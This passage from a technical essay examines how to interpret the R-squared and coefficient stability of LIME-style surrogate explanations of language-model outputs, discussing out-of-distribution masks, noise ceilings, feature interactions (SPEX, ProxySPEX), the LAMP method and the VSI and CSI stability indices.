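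They anticipate the objection that LIME was never meant to calculate such changes. That is fair if the 12 per cent is used to grade LIME. But the inference from R-squared still fails, because many readers do use a coefficient to work out what would have happened if the input had been different.

### Altered prompts that nobody sends

Deleting words also tends to leave broken text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad". The surrogate learns from the model's outputs on hundreds of such fragments, so a high R-squared may only mean that the surrogate describes how the model handles fragments.

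A model's score might fall by 0.05 for each word removed from a twenty-word text, whichever word it is, because the text looks increasingly damaged. A linear surrogate would fit these scores with an R-squared of 1 and give every word a coefficient of 0.05. A reader would conclude that every word is equally important to the answer, but the model would actually be responding to the damage.

Researchers have known about the problem for years. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) showed that models can remain highly confident even when inputs are shortened until they make no sense to people. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argued that erasing a word produces a sentence unlike the model's training data, and that the resulting interpretations are misleading. They proposed averaging the model's prediction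 over plausible replacements for the word.

If an analyst deletes a word and the score drops, the deletion caused the drop, however odd the remaining text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but argue that the explanation can still mislead, because people expect it to show how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence. The model has learned nothing relevant to inputs unlike anything in its training data, so its output on them depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers from which training began. Their example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain one of its predictions, an analyst replaces the word with a blank symbol and compares the two scores. The classifier never saw the blank symbol in training, so its score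 for that symbol doesn't reflect what it learned about sentiment.

Hase and colleagues also measured how the method of removing words affects a model's accuracy. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, on two classification tasks, then removed the same randomly chosen words in five different ways. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when they replaced words with vectors of zeros than when they used the model's own blank symbol. For RoBERTa on the same reviews, cutting the words out, as LIME does, reduced accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than leaving them in place and hiding them from the model's attention. When the researchers also trained the models on incomplete texts, accuracy on such texts rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between the methods almost disappeared.

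The same words were missing in every comparison, so the differences came from how the models responded to the gaps. A surrogate could fit any one of these versions well. Today's large models were trained on far more fragmentary text than BERT was and may handle gaps better, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

Using larger features reduces the damage to the text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that deleting single tokens severely corrupts the syntax of a prompt for open-ended generation, so it applies LIME to whole sentences. Removing a sentence usually leaves grammatical text, but it may also leave a "therefore" with nothing before it or a pronoun that refers to no one.

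### Weak features inside a good average

R-squared adds up squared effects, so a few strong features dominate it. If each word is kept independently and with the same probability, a word with a fifth of another word's coefficient contributes only a twenty-fifth as much to the variance of the predictions. The surrogate can be badly wrong about the weaker word with almost no drop in R-squared.

Suppose a model scores how positive a restaurant review is, and the features are "delicious", "friendly" and "honestly". The first two each add 0.4 to the score. "Honestly" normally adds 0.1, but when both compliments are present the review begins to sound insincere and the word subtracts 0.1 instead. The eight masks give these invented scores:

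| Compliments kept | Score with "honestly" | Score without "honestly" |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "delicious" only | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "friendly" only | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With equal weights, the surrogate has coefficients of 0.35 for "delicious", 0.35 for "friendly" and +0.05 for "honestly", and an R-squared of 0.96. But deleting "honestly" from the original review, which contains all three words, raises the score from 0.7 to 0.8. The coefficient for "honestly" therefore has the wrong sign for the review the surrogate is supposed to explain.

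Correcting the sign would make the fit worse. If the analyst sets the coefficient of "honestly" to −0.1, its true effect in this review, and adjusts only the intercept, R-squared falls to 0.87. Leaving the word out lowers R-squared by only 0.01, to 0.95. Someone choosing among the three surrogates by R-squared would therefore pick the one with the wrong sign. The coefficients of the strong words have the right signs but are also inexact, since deleting "delicious" lowers the score by 0.2, not 0.35.

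A high R-squared is most misleading when the question is about a weak feature. An auditor may want to know whether an applicant's name had any influence on a hiring recommendation. The applicant's experience and qualifications will probably account for most of the variation in the score, so a surrogate could reach an R-squared of 0.95 almost entirely by capturing their effects. A small effect of the name could fall within the remaining 5 per cent, and the surrogate could miss or reverse it.

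*s-LIME* reports a similar mismatch between R-squared and the share of the model's features that the surrogates recovered. For a logistic regression on diabetes data, LIME's surrogates had an average R-squared of 0.99 but recovered only 88 per cent of the features that the model used. For a decision tree on the same data, the average R-squared was only 0.46, but the surrogates recovered 94 per cent.

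### Agreement with the model and agreement with the facts

A surrogate that describes the model well may still explain little about why the model predicts accurately. Eshbaugh tested this with neural networks that predict a number from a table of data. For each network, he fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions and measured the R-squared. He then checked how well the surrogate predicted the true values.

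On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's R-squared against the network was 0.92. Against the actual costs, R-squared was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a plain linear regression trained directly on the data, and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate therefore reproduced most of the network's behavior without capturing what made the network more accurate than the regression.

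This result follows partly from the method. A plain least-squares regression has the smallest squared error of any linear model on the data used to fit it, so no linear surrogate of a network can beat it there. The size of the gap is informative, however. The surrogate reproduces the network's outputs, including their errors, but lacks the network's non-linear part, so it has nothing to compensate for those errors.

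Eshbaugh's second case concerns house prices in California. He trained the network on districts in the middle 80 per cent of the income range and then applied it to the poorest and richest tenths. In the poorest tenth, the surrogate's R-squared against the network fell to 0.29, which would have warned a user. In the richest tenth it was about 0.65, nearly the same as in the middle range. But the surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range, and more accurately than the network in the richest tenth. The network had become unreliable for the richest districts, and a user could not have detected this from R-squared.

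These were surrogates for a whole data set, not for a single input, and they don't show that a surrogate misdescribes its model. They do count against the further step, which readers often take, of treating heavily weighted words as good grounds for the output. If a language model suggests a diagnosis and the surrogate puts most of the weight on "chest pain", a high R-squared may support the claim that the model's output followed those words, but not the claim that they were good grounds for the diagnosis.

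### What a high R-squared does support

R-squared has a good defence against most of these examples. A surrogate's coefficients describe average behaviour over a neighbourhood, and they are often correct as averages. In the email example, keeping "today" raises the score by 0.5 on average over the four masks for both the AND model and the OR model. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's coefficients have a similar meaning in general. With a wide kernel and a long text, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the model's average output when that word is present and its typical average output when another word is present.

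R-squared is the right measure for a claim about averages. It gives the share of the variation in the output scores that a sum of separate word effects can reproduce, over the altered prompts that the analyst chose. The value of 0.67 for the emails means that separate effects can't reproduce a third of the variation, so an analyst should suspect an interaction.

Nanduri and colleagues write that a high local R-squared makes the coefficients good representations of local behaviour. This is defensible if "local" means the sampled masks and "behaviour" means the average over those masks. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's description of a high-fidelity explanation as "trustworthy" needs the same two conditions. Most readers of a bar chart will not apply these conditions, and will conclude from a long bar beside "today" that the model would have answered differently without that word.

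An analyst can avoid much of the confusion by stating the average in words. A good fit supports the statement "Across versions of this email with words removed, the model was more likely to answer 'urgent' when 'today' was present." The claim "The model answered 'urgent' because of 'today'" is instead about the original email, and the analyst can check it with one more query by deleting the word and seeing whether the answer changes.

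## What a low R-squared can mean

Whether an explanation with a low R-squared is still useful depends on the source of the variation that its surrogate misses. With plenty of masks and no penalty, R-squared is approximately

$$R^2=\frac{V_{\text{lin}}}{V_{\text{lin}}+V_{\text{int}}+V_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{lin}}$ is the variance of the best additive surrogate's predictions, and $V_{\text{int}}$ is the variance due to interactions between features. $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance due to decoding noise, which is the variation between answers to identical prompts. All three variances use the kernel weights. The invented prompts below have the same R-squared for different reasons.

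| Response | $V_{\text{lin}}$ | $V_{\text{int}}$ | $V_{\text{noise}}$ | Standard deviation of scores | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not additive | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Noisy | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0300 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Flat | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

If the model's response isn't additive, the coefficients leave out most of what the model does with the text. If the response is noisy, the coefficients may still describe the model's average behaviour accurately. If the response is flat, no alteration changes the output much, so the ranking of the features hardly matters.

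### Noise and the highest R-squared it allows

No surrogate can predict the difference between two answers to the same prompt. The best possible surrogate would predict the average score for each mask exactly, and its errors would still have variance $V_{\text{noise}}$. Its R-squared is the noise ceiling:

$$R^2_{\max}=\frac{V_{\text{lin}}+V_{\text{int}}}{V_{\text{lin}}+V_{\text{int}}+V_{\text{noise}}}.$$

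Suppose the linear variance is 0.03, the total systematic variance is 0.04 and the decoding variance is 0.01. R-squared is then 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60, and its ceiling is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. Dividing R-squared by its ceiling gives a noise-corrected R-squared of 0.75, which is the linear share of the systematic variance, 0.03 / 0.04. Noise and interactions each account for half of the missing 0.40.

The idea of a ceiling on R-squared comes from neuroscience, where the same stimulus never produces exactly the same brain response twice. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* describes how researchers estimate the ceiling by repeating an experiment and measuring how much of the response recurs. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* applies the idea to psychological test scores, and points out that without a ceiling nobody can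 tell whether the model or the measurement is at fault for a low R-squared.

An analyst can estimate the ceiling by sending each altered prompt twice. The correlation between the first and second answers across masks is the systematic variance divided by the total variance, which is the ceiling. In the example it would be 0.80. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* uses a version of this method with six repeats of each test sound. It averages the odd and even repeats separately, then divides the correlation between prediction and response by the square root of the correlation between the two averages.

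The correction needs a held-out R-squared, because dividing an inflated in-sample value by the ceiling can give more than 1. The correction is also unreliable when the ceiling is low. If R-squared is 0.05 and the ceiling is somewhere between 0.04 and 0.12, the corrected value could be anything from 0.42 to an impossible 1.25.

Averaging several answers per mask reduces the noise. With four repeats, the decoding variance in the example falls to 0.0025 and the raw R-squared rises to 0.03 / 0.0425, or about 0.71, while the corrected value stays at 0.75.

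However, the higher R-squared can come with worse coefficients. On randomly drawn masks, the sampling variance of a coefficient is roughly proportional to the residual variance divided by the number of masks. If the analyst can afford $B$ queries and sends each mask $r$ times, only $B/r$ different masks remain, and the variance is proportional to

$$\frac{V_{\text{int}}+V_{\text{noise}}/r}{B/r}=\frac{r\,V_{\text{int}}+V_{\text{noise}}}{B}.$$

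This is 0.02 / $B$ with one answer per mask and 0.05 / $B$ with four. Using four answers therefore makes the standard errors of the coefficients about 1.6 times as large, even though it improves R-squared. It is usually better to repeat only a sample of the masks to estimate the ceiling, and to use the other queries for new masks.

Noise matters most when the output score is a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose a model answers "urgent" with probability 0.6 when an email contains "outage" and 0.4 when it doesn't, and half the masks keep the word. The variance of these probabilities is 0.01, but a single answer scored as 1 or 0 has a variance of 0.24 around its probability. Even a surrogate with exactly the right coefficient would therefore have an R-squared of only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.24) = 0.04.

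### Outputs that hardly move

An analyst can tell whether a response is flat by comparing the standard deviation of the output scores with the smallest change that would matter to the user. If the standard deviation is 0.02 and changes below 0.05 don't matter, the useful finding is that none of the alterations mattered much, and a low R-squared is no reason to reject the explanation.

In *LAMP*, an AISTATS conference paper, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) attribute the low R-squared of their own surrogates to flat responses. The features in LAMP (Local Attribution Mapping Probe) are reasons that the language model gives for a classification, which the paper calls factors. For a film review, one factor might be the quality of the acting.

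Chen and colleagues first ask the model for the probability that a text belongs to a class, along with five factors and a weight for the importance of each. They ask ten times, then have the model condense the fifty factors into five. They multiply each weight by a random number close to 1, send the text back with the same factors and the altered weights, and record the new probability. After 50 such queries, they fit an ordinary least-squares regression of the probability on the weights, with no kernel weighting. The text never changes, so the coefficients describe how the model's stated probability responds to the stated importance of each factor.

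In tests of four models on three datasets, the average R-squared ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. The datasets were IMDB film reviews; Pseudo-Harmful, a set of prompts that may only look harmful; and HateBenchSet, a set of comments generated by language models, some of them hateful.

| Model | IMDB | Pseudo-Harmful | HateBenchSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
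| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Chen and colleagues say that removing predictors can never raise their R-squared, but this is true only of in-sample values. A fit to pure noise with five factors and 50 queries would have an expected R-squared of 5/49, or about 0.10. Adjusting for this chance fit lowers the best average R-squared from 0.42 to about 0.35 and the worst from 0.16 to about 0.06.

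They argue that the low values reflect the shape of the model's response, which is steep when the model is uncertain and flat when it is confident. To support this, they compared texts whose predicted probability was between 0.2 and 0.8 with texts whose probability was nearer to 0 or 1. R-squared was lower for the confident predictions in all twelve combinations of model and data set. For Gemini on IMDB, it was 0.26 for confident predictions and 0.58 for uncertain ones, but for Mistral on HateBenchSet the difference was only 0.02. The coefficients were also generally smaller when the model was confident, especially for probabilities near 0.

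However, small coefficients alone can't lower R-squared. If a model's whole response shrinks to a tenth of its size, the explained variation and the total variation shrink by the same factor, so R-squared stays the same. An almost flat but exactly linear response has an R-squared of 1. Flatness lowers R-squared only if some other variation, such as decoding noise or the rounding of probabilities that the model states in text, doesn't shrink too. Either is plausible here, but Chen and colleagues don't separately estimate the decoding noise, so we can't tell from their data whether the response is flat and noisy or flat and curved.

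Chen and colleagues' second argument uses the Harvey–Collier test, which fits the regression to a growing number of observations and predicts the next one each time. If the true relationship is linear, the prediction errors should average zero. The test did not reject linearity for 466 of 529 surrogates. When they excluded 34 surrogates with an R-squared of zero, about 94 per cent of the rest passed.

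We would expect this from linear responses, since a test at the usual 5 per cent level rejects about one truly linear surrogate in twenty. But the test can miss curvature when the data are noisy, as they are with 50 observations and an R-squared of 0.2. It also detects a curve best when the observations are sorted by one of the predictors, because the errors then drift in one direction. In random order the errors largely cancel, and Chen and colleagues don't mention sorting the observations.

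They also estimated, from the curvature of each response, how far the weights could move before a linear fit became unsuitable, and discarded samples beyond that distance. The average R-squared rose by 0.012 to 0.161. The largest gain, for Gemini on IMDB, suggests that curvature or a few extreme samples had contributed to the low value. The gains are hard to interpret, though, because R-squared also rose by 0.029 for GPT-4.1-mini on IMDB and by 0.014 for Mistral on Pseudo-Harmful, where the reported loss of precision is what dropping no samples would produce.

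### Low R-squared and small errors on rewritten texts

A low R-squared does not necessarily mean large errors. Chen and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite each text to emphasize particular factors more or less. The model under study then returned a probability and factor weights for the new version. The researchers put these weights into the surrogate fitted to the original text and calculated the squared difference between the surrogate's prediction and the model's probability.

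They ran similar tests on surrogates whose features were words. One was a version of LIME, and another used SHAP, which divides a model's output among the features according to their average contribution across many combinations. They also tested a baseline that always predicted the LAMP surrogate's intercept. The table gives the mean squared errors on IMDB.

| Model | LAMP | SHAP | LIME | Intercept only |
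|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.361 | 0.120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.721 | 0.302 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.572 | 0.072 |
| Mistral Large | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.617 | 0.021 |

LAMP's errors ranged from 0.009 to 0.043 and LIME's from 0.36 to 0.72. Yet Chen and colleagues describe the two methods' R-squared values as comparable, and LIME's was equal or higher in nine of the twelve combinations of model and data set. These results alone don't show that R-squared is unrelated to how well a surrogate predicts, or that words are bad features.

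The paper's method of fitting the word-level regression undermines both conclusions. For each text, the method uses 50 altered versions, each with between 10 and 30 per cent of the words deleted, and fits a coefficient for every word by ordinary least squares. The paper mentions neither feature selection nor a penalty. IMDB reviews usually have well over a hundred words, so the regression had more coefficients than altered versions to fit, and the in-sample R-squared should have been 1, not the 0.26 to 0.41 reported for LIME on IMDB. Either those values came from a different fit, or the description leaves out a step.

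A regression with more words than masks also has no unique solution, so many sets of coefficients can fit the 50 scores equally well but give very different predictions for a new text. LIME's error of 0.72 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.85, far worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. The failure seems to come more from the poorly determined regression than from using words as features, especially since SHAP also used words and did about as well as LAMP on these reviews.

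LAMP had a further advantage. For each rewritten text, the model reported both factor weights and a probability, and LAMP's surrogate used those weights to predict that probability. The only input to a word-level surrogate is which of the original words remain, and it has no coefficients for new ones. The comparison therefore can't show that factors explain a model better than words do, or establish how R-squared relates to prediction error.

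LAMP's small errors don't prove that its coefficients are right. The rewritten texts stayed close to the originals, and a confident model may give nearly the same probability for both. A surrogate could then predict well just by reproducing the original probability. The most informative baseline would be to predict that probability for every rewritten text, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

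Chen and colleagues also asked people whether the sign of each coefficient matched the direction they expected. Agreement ranged from 60 to 84 per cent on the three data sets. On a fourth set, of medical cases, it ranged from 46 to 70 per cent, while the three specialists who judged those cases agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. In their talk slides, they present this as evidence that LAMP captures meaningful patterns. The agreement suggests that the signs are plausible, but a model may also respond in ways that people don't expect.

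When a response is flat because probabilities are close to 0 or 1, it can help to change the output score from the probability to its logit, the logarithm of the odds. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is less than one percentage point, but the logit falls from 6.9 to 4.6. Computing the logit requires the model's actual probabilities, since a probability stated in text is usually too rounded. The coefficients then describe changes in the log-odds, so the report should still state how little the probability moved.

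A model can also give a flat response while relying on the text. The score for a review with ten compliments may stay at 0.99 whichever one the analyst deletes, as in the OR example, even though the compliments together decide the answer. Masks that remove more of the text would reveal this, but they would also make the explanation less local.

### Effects that depend on other features

If the scores vary enough to matter and the noise-corrected R-squared is still low, the likely cause is interaction. Repeated answers allow a formal check, the lack-of-fit test. Minitab's *Lack-of-fit and lack-of-fit tests* explains that omitted interactions are a common reason for lack of fit, and that differences between observations with identical inputs can only be random. The test compares the surrogate's misses with those random differences. With $n$ equally weighted masks, $k$ features and $r$ answers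 per mask, the statistic is

$$F=\frac{r\sum_i(\bar y_i-\hat y_i)^2/(n-k-1)}{\sum_i\sum_j(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2/\big(n(r-1)\big)},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is answer $j$ for mask $i$, $\bar y_i$ is the average for that mask and $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction. If the response is additive, $F$ should be near 1. With the variances from the noise example, an interaction variance of 0.01 and four answers per mask, the numerator is about 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05 and the denominator 0.01, so $F$ is about 5. For 50 masks and ten features, anything above roughly 1.5 would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

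The test doesn't identify which features interact. To find them, the analyst needs a surrogate with terms for groups of features. The main difficulty is the number of groups. A text of 20 sentences has 190 pairs of sentences, and a text of 400 words has 79,800 pairs of words and over ten million groups of three. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially, which makes exhaustive search infeasible.

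Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed SPEX, a method for finding the important groups of words without testing every group. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" each a positive coefficient, even though the praise comes from the two words together.

SPEX writes the surrogate as a sum over groups of features. Let $s_j$ be −1 if the mask keeps feature $j$ and +1 if it removes it. Then

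$$\hat f=\sum_{T}F(T)\prod_{j\in T}s_j,$$

where $T$ is a group of features and $F(T)$ its coefficient. An additive surrogate contains only the constant and groups of one feature. If all masks count equally, the terms are uncorrelated, and each group's share of the variance is proportional to its squared coefficient. The highest R-squared that an additive surrogate can reach is therefore

$$R^2_{\text{lin}}=\frac{\sum_{|T|=1}F(T)^2}{\sum_{|T|\geq1}F(T)^2}.$$

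For the AND model of the two-word email, the score is $(1-s_1-s_2+s_1s_2)/4$. The three terms after the constant are equally large, and two of them involve only one word, so the formula gives an R-squared of 2/3, the same as we got from the four equally weighted masks.

SPEX assumes that only a few groups have large coefficients. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, and decodes the important groups from the model's outputs. Kang and colleagues measured the unweighted R-squared on 10,000 fresh random masks per text. For film reviews, the output score was the logit for "positive" from a small classifier, DistilBERT. For HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the score was based on the probability that a small Llama model assigned to its original answer.

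| Text | LIME | Additive, equal weights | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.62 | not feasible | 0.76 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

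These output scores are computed from the model's probabilities, not from sampled answers, so decoding noise can't explain the low values. For the shortest reviews, interactions account for practically all of the variation that LIME misses, and pairwise interactions alone account for most of it. An additive regression with equal weights does no better than LIME in these rows, so LIME's local kernel isn't the cause, though it could be a disadvantage in a test on random masks.

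SPEX also leaves 29 per cent of the variation unexplained for the longest reviews, where its R-squared is 0.71. The unexplained part presumably comes from many small interactions or from groups larger than the method can decode. The R-squared of a richer surrogate is therefore only a lower bound on how much of the response is systematic.

These tests used masks drawn at random from all possible masks, so most removed about half of the text. Interactions may matter less when an analyst removes only two or three sentences at a time, and the same additive surrogate could then have a much higher R-squared.

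SPEX also needs many queries, up to 43,000 for each of the longest reviews at the setting used for the table. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number roughly tenfold by using a pattern in the interactions. When a group of features mattered, the smaller groups within it usually did too. In the cases they examined, over 80 per cent of the groups formed by leaving one feature out of an important group were also important.

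ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees, a flexible model made of many small decision trees, to the outputs for randomly masked texts. It then extracts the group coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. Butler and colleagues compared it with an additive lasso regression on 1,000 fresh masks per text. They varied the number of training masks from $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ for $n$ features, or about 7,000 to 28,000 queries for a 400-word review.

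The lasso's R-squared levelled off as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX's kept rising. On average across the data sets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent better at reproducing the model's outputs. An analyst can look for the same plateau without using either method. If the held-out R-squared of an additive surrogate stops rising well below the noise ceiling, more masks won't raise it.

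Boosted trees are useful for diagnosis even if the analyst never shows them to the reader. If they have a much higher R-squared than the additive surrogate on the same fresh masks, the response isn't additive. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the response is additive, because the trees can miss interactions. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do badly when large groups matter but their smaller parts don't, and a few hundred masks may be too few for any flexible model.

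### What the reader loses with interactions

An additive explanation of a 20-sentence text has 20 coefficients, which a reader can easily rank. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 group coefficients to match the R-squared of the full set in their film-review and image-captioning tasks. A group coefficient is also hard to interpret. The effect of deleting the group depends on every other term containing one of its features, so the coefficient alone doesn't give that effect. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both list this difficulty as a limitation of their methods.

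Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was reacting to the familiar wording of the original problem. This hypothesis is more informative than SHAP's two scores for "trolley", but a reader has to infer it from SPEX's group of four words.

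Short prompts allow simpler options. With 20 features, an analyst can include all 190 pairs in a lasso regression, report the few that matter, and leave the rest of the bar chart as it is. Treating "never fails" as a single feature removes the interaction between the two words, but the explanation then can't show the effect of either word alone.

### Steps for a low value

The cheapest checks come first, since several of them need no new queries.

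1. Check the calculation. A strong penalty, too few masks for the number of features, or a surrogate fitted with one set of weights and scored with another can all lower the held-out R-squared. If it is negative, the analyst should use more masks or fewer features before considering anything else.
2. Look at the standard deviation of the output scores and the surrogate's root-mean-square error. If the scores vary less than the user would care about, report that the output hardly moved under these alterations. If the model's probabilities are available and lie close to 0 or 1, try the logit as the output score.
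3. Send a sample of the altered prompts at least twice and estimate the noise ceiling. If R-squared is close to the ceiling, the additive surrogate is adequate, and the remaining problem is the precision of its coefficients. More masks will improve that, as will a less noisy output score.
4. If R-squared is well below the ceiling, add pairs of features or fit boosted trees to the same masks, and compare the results on fresh ones. A clear improvement means that the additive coefficients are averages over different situations. The analyst should then report the main interactions, merge the features involved, or restrict the explanation to smaller alterations.
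5. If the richer surrogate does no better, report the additive R-squared with the ceiling and leave the gap unexplained. The coefficients can still suggest which features to test by deletion, but they shouldn't appear as a complete account of the output.

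## Repeating the explanation with other random seeds

Coefficient stability, the other common check on a surrogate, measures how much the coefficients change when the analyst changes the seed. If a word ranks first in one run and fourth in the next, a reader shouldn't rely on either ranking. Some change is inevitable, though, and the analyst can usually predict its size from a single run.

### Why coefficients move between seeds

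If a model's response were exactly additive and free of decoding noise, every seed would give the same coefficients, as long as the surrogate was fitted with enough masks and no penalty. Coefficients vary between seeds because, with a limited number of masks, interactions and decoding noise never balance out perfectly between the masks that keep a feature and those that drop it.

The size of the movement is easy to work out when the masks count equally and keep each feature independently half the time. A coefficient is then roughly the average score of the $n/2$ masks with the feature minus the average of the $n/2$ masks without it, after allowing for the other features. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the residuals, which are the differences between the model's scores and the surrogate's predictions. Each average has a variance of $s^2/(n/2)$, so their difference has a variance of $4s^2/n$,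 and the standard error of the coefficient is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the coefficient from one run and the value it would approach with unlimited masks. With $s=0.1$ and 100 masks, the standard error is 0.02.

Suppose two features have coefficients that average 0.10 and 0.08 over many seeds. The difference between their estimates in a single run has a standard error of $\sqrt2\times0.02$, or 0.028, which is larger than the true difference of 0.02. If the errors are normally distributed, the two features swap rank in about 24 per cent of runs. The table also shows how often a weak feature, with a coefficient of 0.01, gets a negative estimate.

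| Masks | Standard error | 0.10 and 0.08 swap rank | 0.01 comes out negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 24% | 31% |
| 400 | 0.010 | 8% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1% | 6% |

To estimate $s$ from a single run, the analyst divides the sum of squared residuals by $n-k-1$, where $k$ is the number of features, and takes the square root. If the kernel weights differ but the residuals are about the same size everywhere, the effective number of masks replaces $n$.

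A mask that deletes only a few features gives less information. If each mask keeps a feature with probability $p$, the standard error of that feature's coefficient is $s/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Masks that remove about two sentences out of twenty have $p=0.9$, which gives a standard error of $3.3s/\sqrt n$. But the residuals may be smaller with these masks, because fewer features are missing together.

### Features that the masks rarely separate

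The formula assumes that the masks vary each feature independently. If the mask entries of two features have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of each feature's coefficient grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At a correlation of 0.95, this factor is about 3.2, so restoring the original precision would take about ten times as many masks.

A correlation of 0.95 means that 97.5 per cent of the masks either keep both features or drop both, so only two or three masks in 100 keep one without the other. As a result, the coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08 swap rank in about 44 per cent of runs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their sum is still precise, with a standard error of about 0.02, because the chance errors in the two coefficients tend to cancel. The analyst can therefore merge the two features and report their joint effect.

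Researchers who work with observed data often have to accept such correlations, but an analyst explaining a prompt chooses the masks and can draw the features independently. LIME's standard sampling for text instead draws the number of words to delete first, so some masks remove nearly every word and others almost none. In a long text, this gives every pair of words a correlation of about one third and raises the standard errors by about 22 per cent, before kernel weighting.

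### How to run the repeats

Only the seed should change between runs. The model version, prompt, features, replacement text, sampling scheme, number of masks, kernel width, penalty, output score and decoding settings should stay the same. Changing the kernel width, for example, would also change the coefficients, but that would measure their sensitivity to the design rather than to random sampling.

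Ten repeats are common, but they estimate the standard deviation of a coefficient only to within about 24 per cent. If a coefficient is positive in all ten, it could still be negative in up to 26 per cent of all possible runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty repeats reduce these figures to 16 and 14 per cent, so twenty is a reasonable default when queries take little time or money.

The report should give an interval for each coefficient, the share of runs in which it has the same sign, and the overlap between the top $k$ features of different runs. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations across runs shows roughly where the coefficient from another single run would fall. The analyst chooses $k$ in advance and averages the overlap over all pairs of runs. The report should also state the overlap formula, because different formulas give different values. If two runs share four of their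 top five features, the plain overlap is 0.8, but the Jaccard index, which divides by the number of distinct features in the two lists, is 0.67.

Sign agreement across a few seeds is weak evidence about any single feature, because a feature with no effect would show the same sign across three seeds in a quarter of cases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much certain concepts in the input changed a language model's acceptance rate, and repeated the measurement with three seeds for generating the altered inputs. All nine concepts kept their sign, and the standard deviation across seeds averaged 0.64 percentage points. But the effect of Spanish language ability varied from 2.6 to 1.4 to 0.7 points across the three seeds.

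The analyst should use all the runs, because a surrogate fitted to their combined masks is more precise than one fitted to any single run. With $s=0.1$, a coefficient's standard error is 0.014 in each of twenty runs with 200 masks, and 0.003 in the pooled surrogate. The report should present the pooled coefficients with their own intervals, and use the spread between runs to show how unreliable a single run would have been.

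### The Variables and Coefficients Stability Indices

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two indices for repeated explanations. Both range from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. For each pair of runs, the analyst counts the features that both selected and divides by the number each run could select. The VSI is the average over all pairs. Suppose three runs each select three words from an email. Two runs select "outage", "today" and "refund", and the third selects "outage", "today" and "please". One pair shares all three words and the other two pairs share two each, so the VSI is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3, or about 78 per cent.

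Different runs will select some of the same features by chance. Visani and colleagues explained a credit-scoring model with 20 features, using ten runs that each selected seven. Selecting seven at random would give an average VSI of 35. If the surrogate uses all the features, the VSI is always 100 and gives no information.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares coefficient values across runs. For each run, the analyst computes a 95 per cent confidence interval for each selected feature's coefficient. For each feature, the analyst then takes every pair of runs that selected it and calculates the share of pairs whose intervals overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

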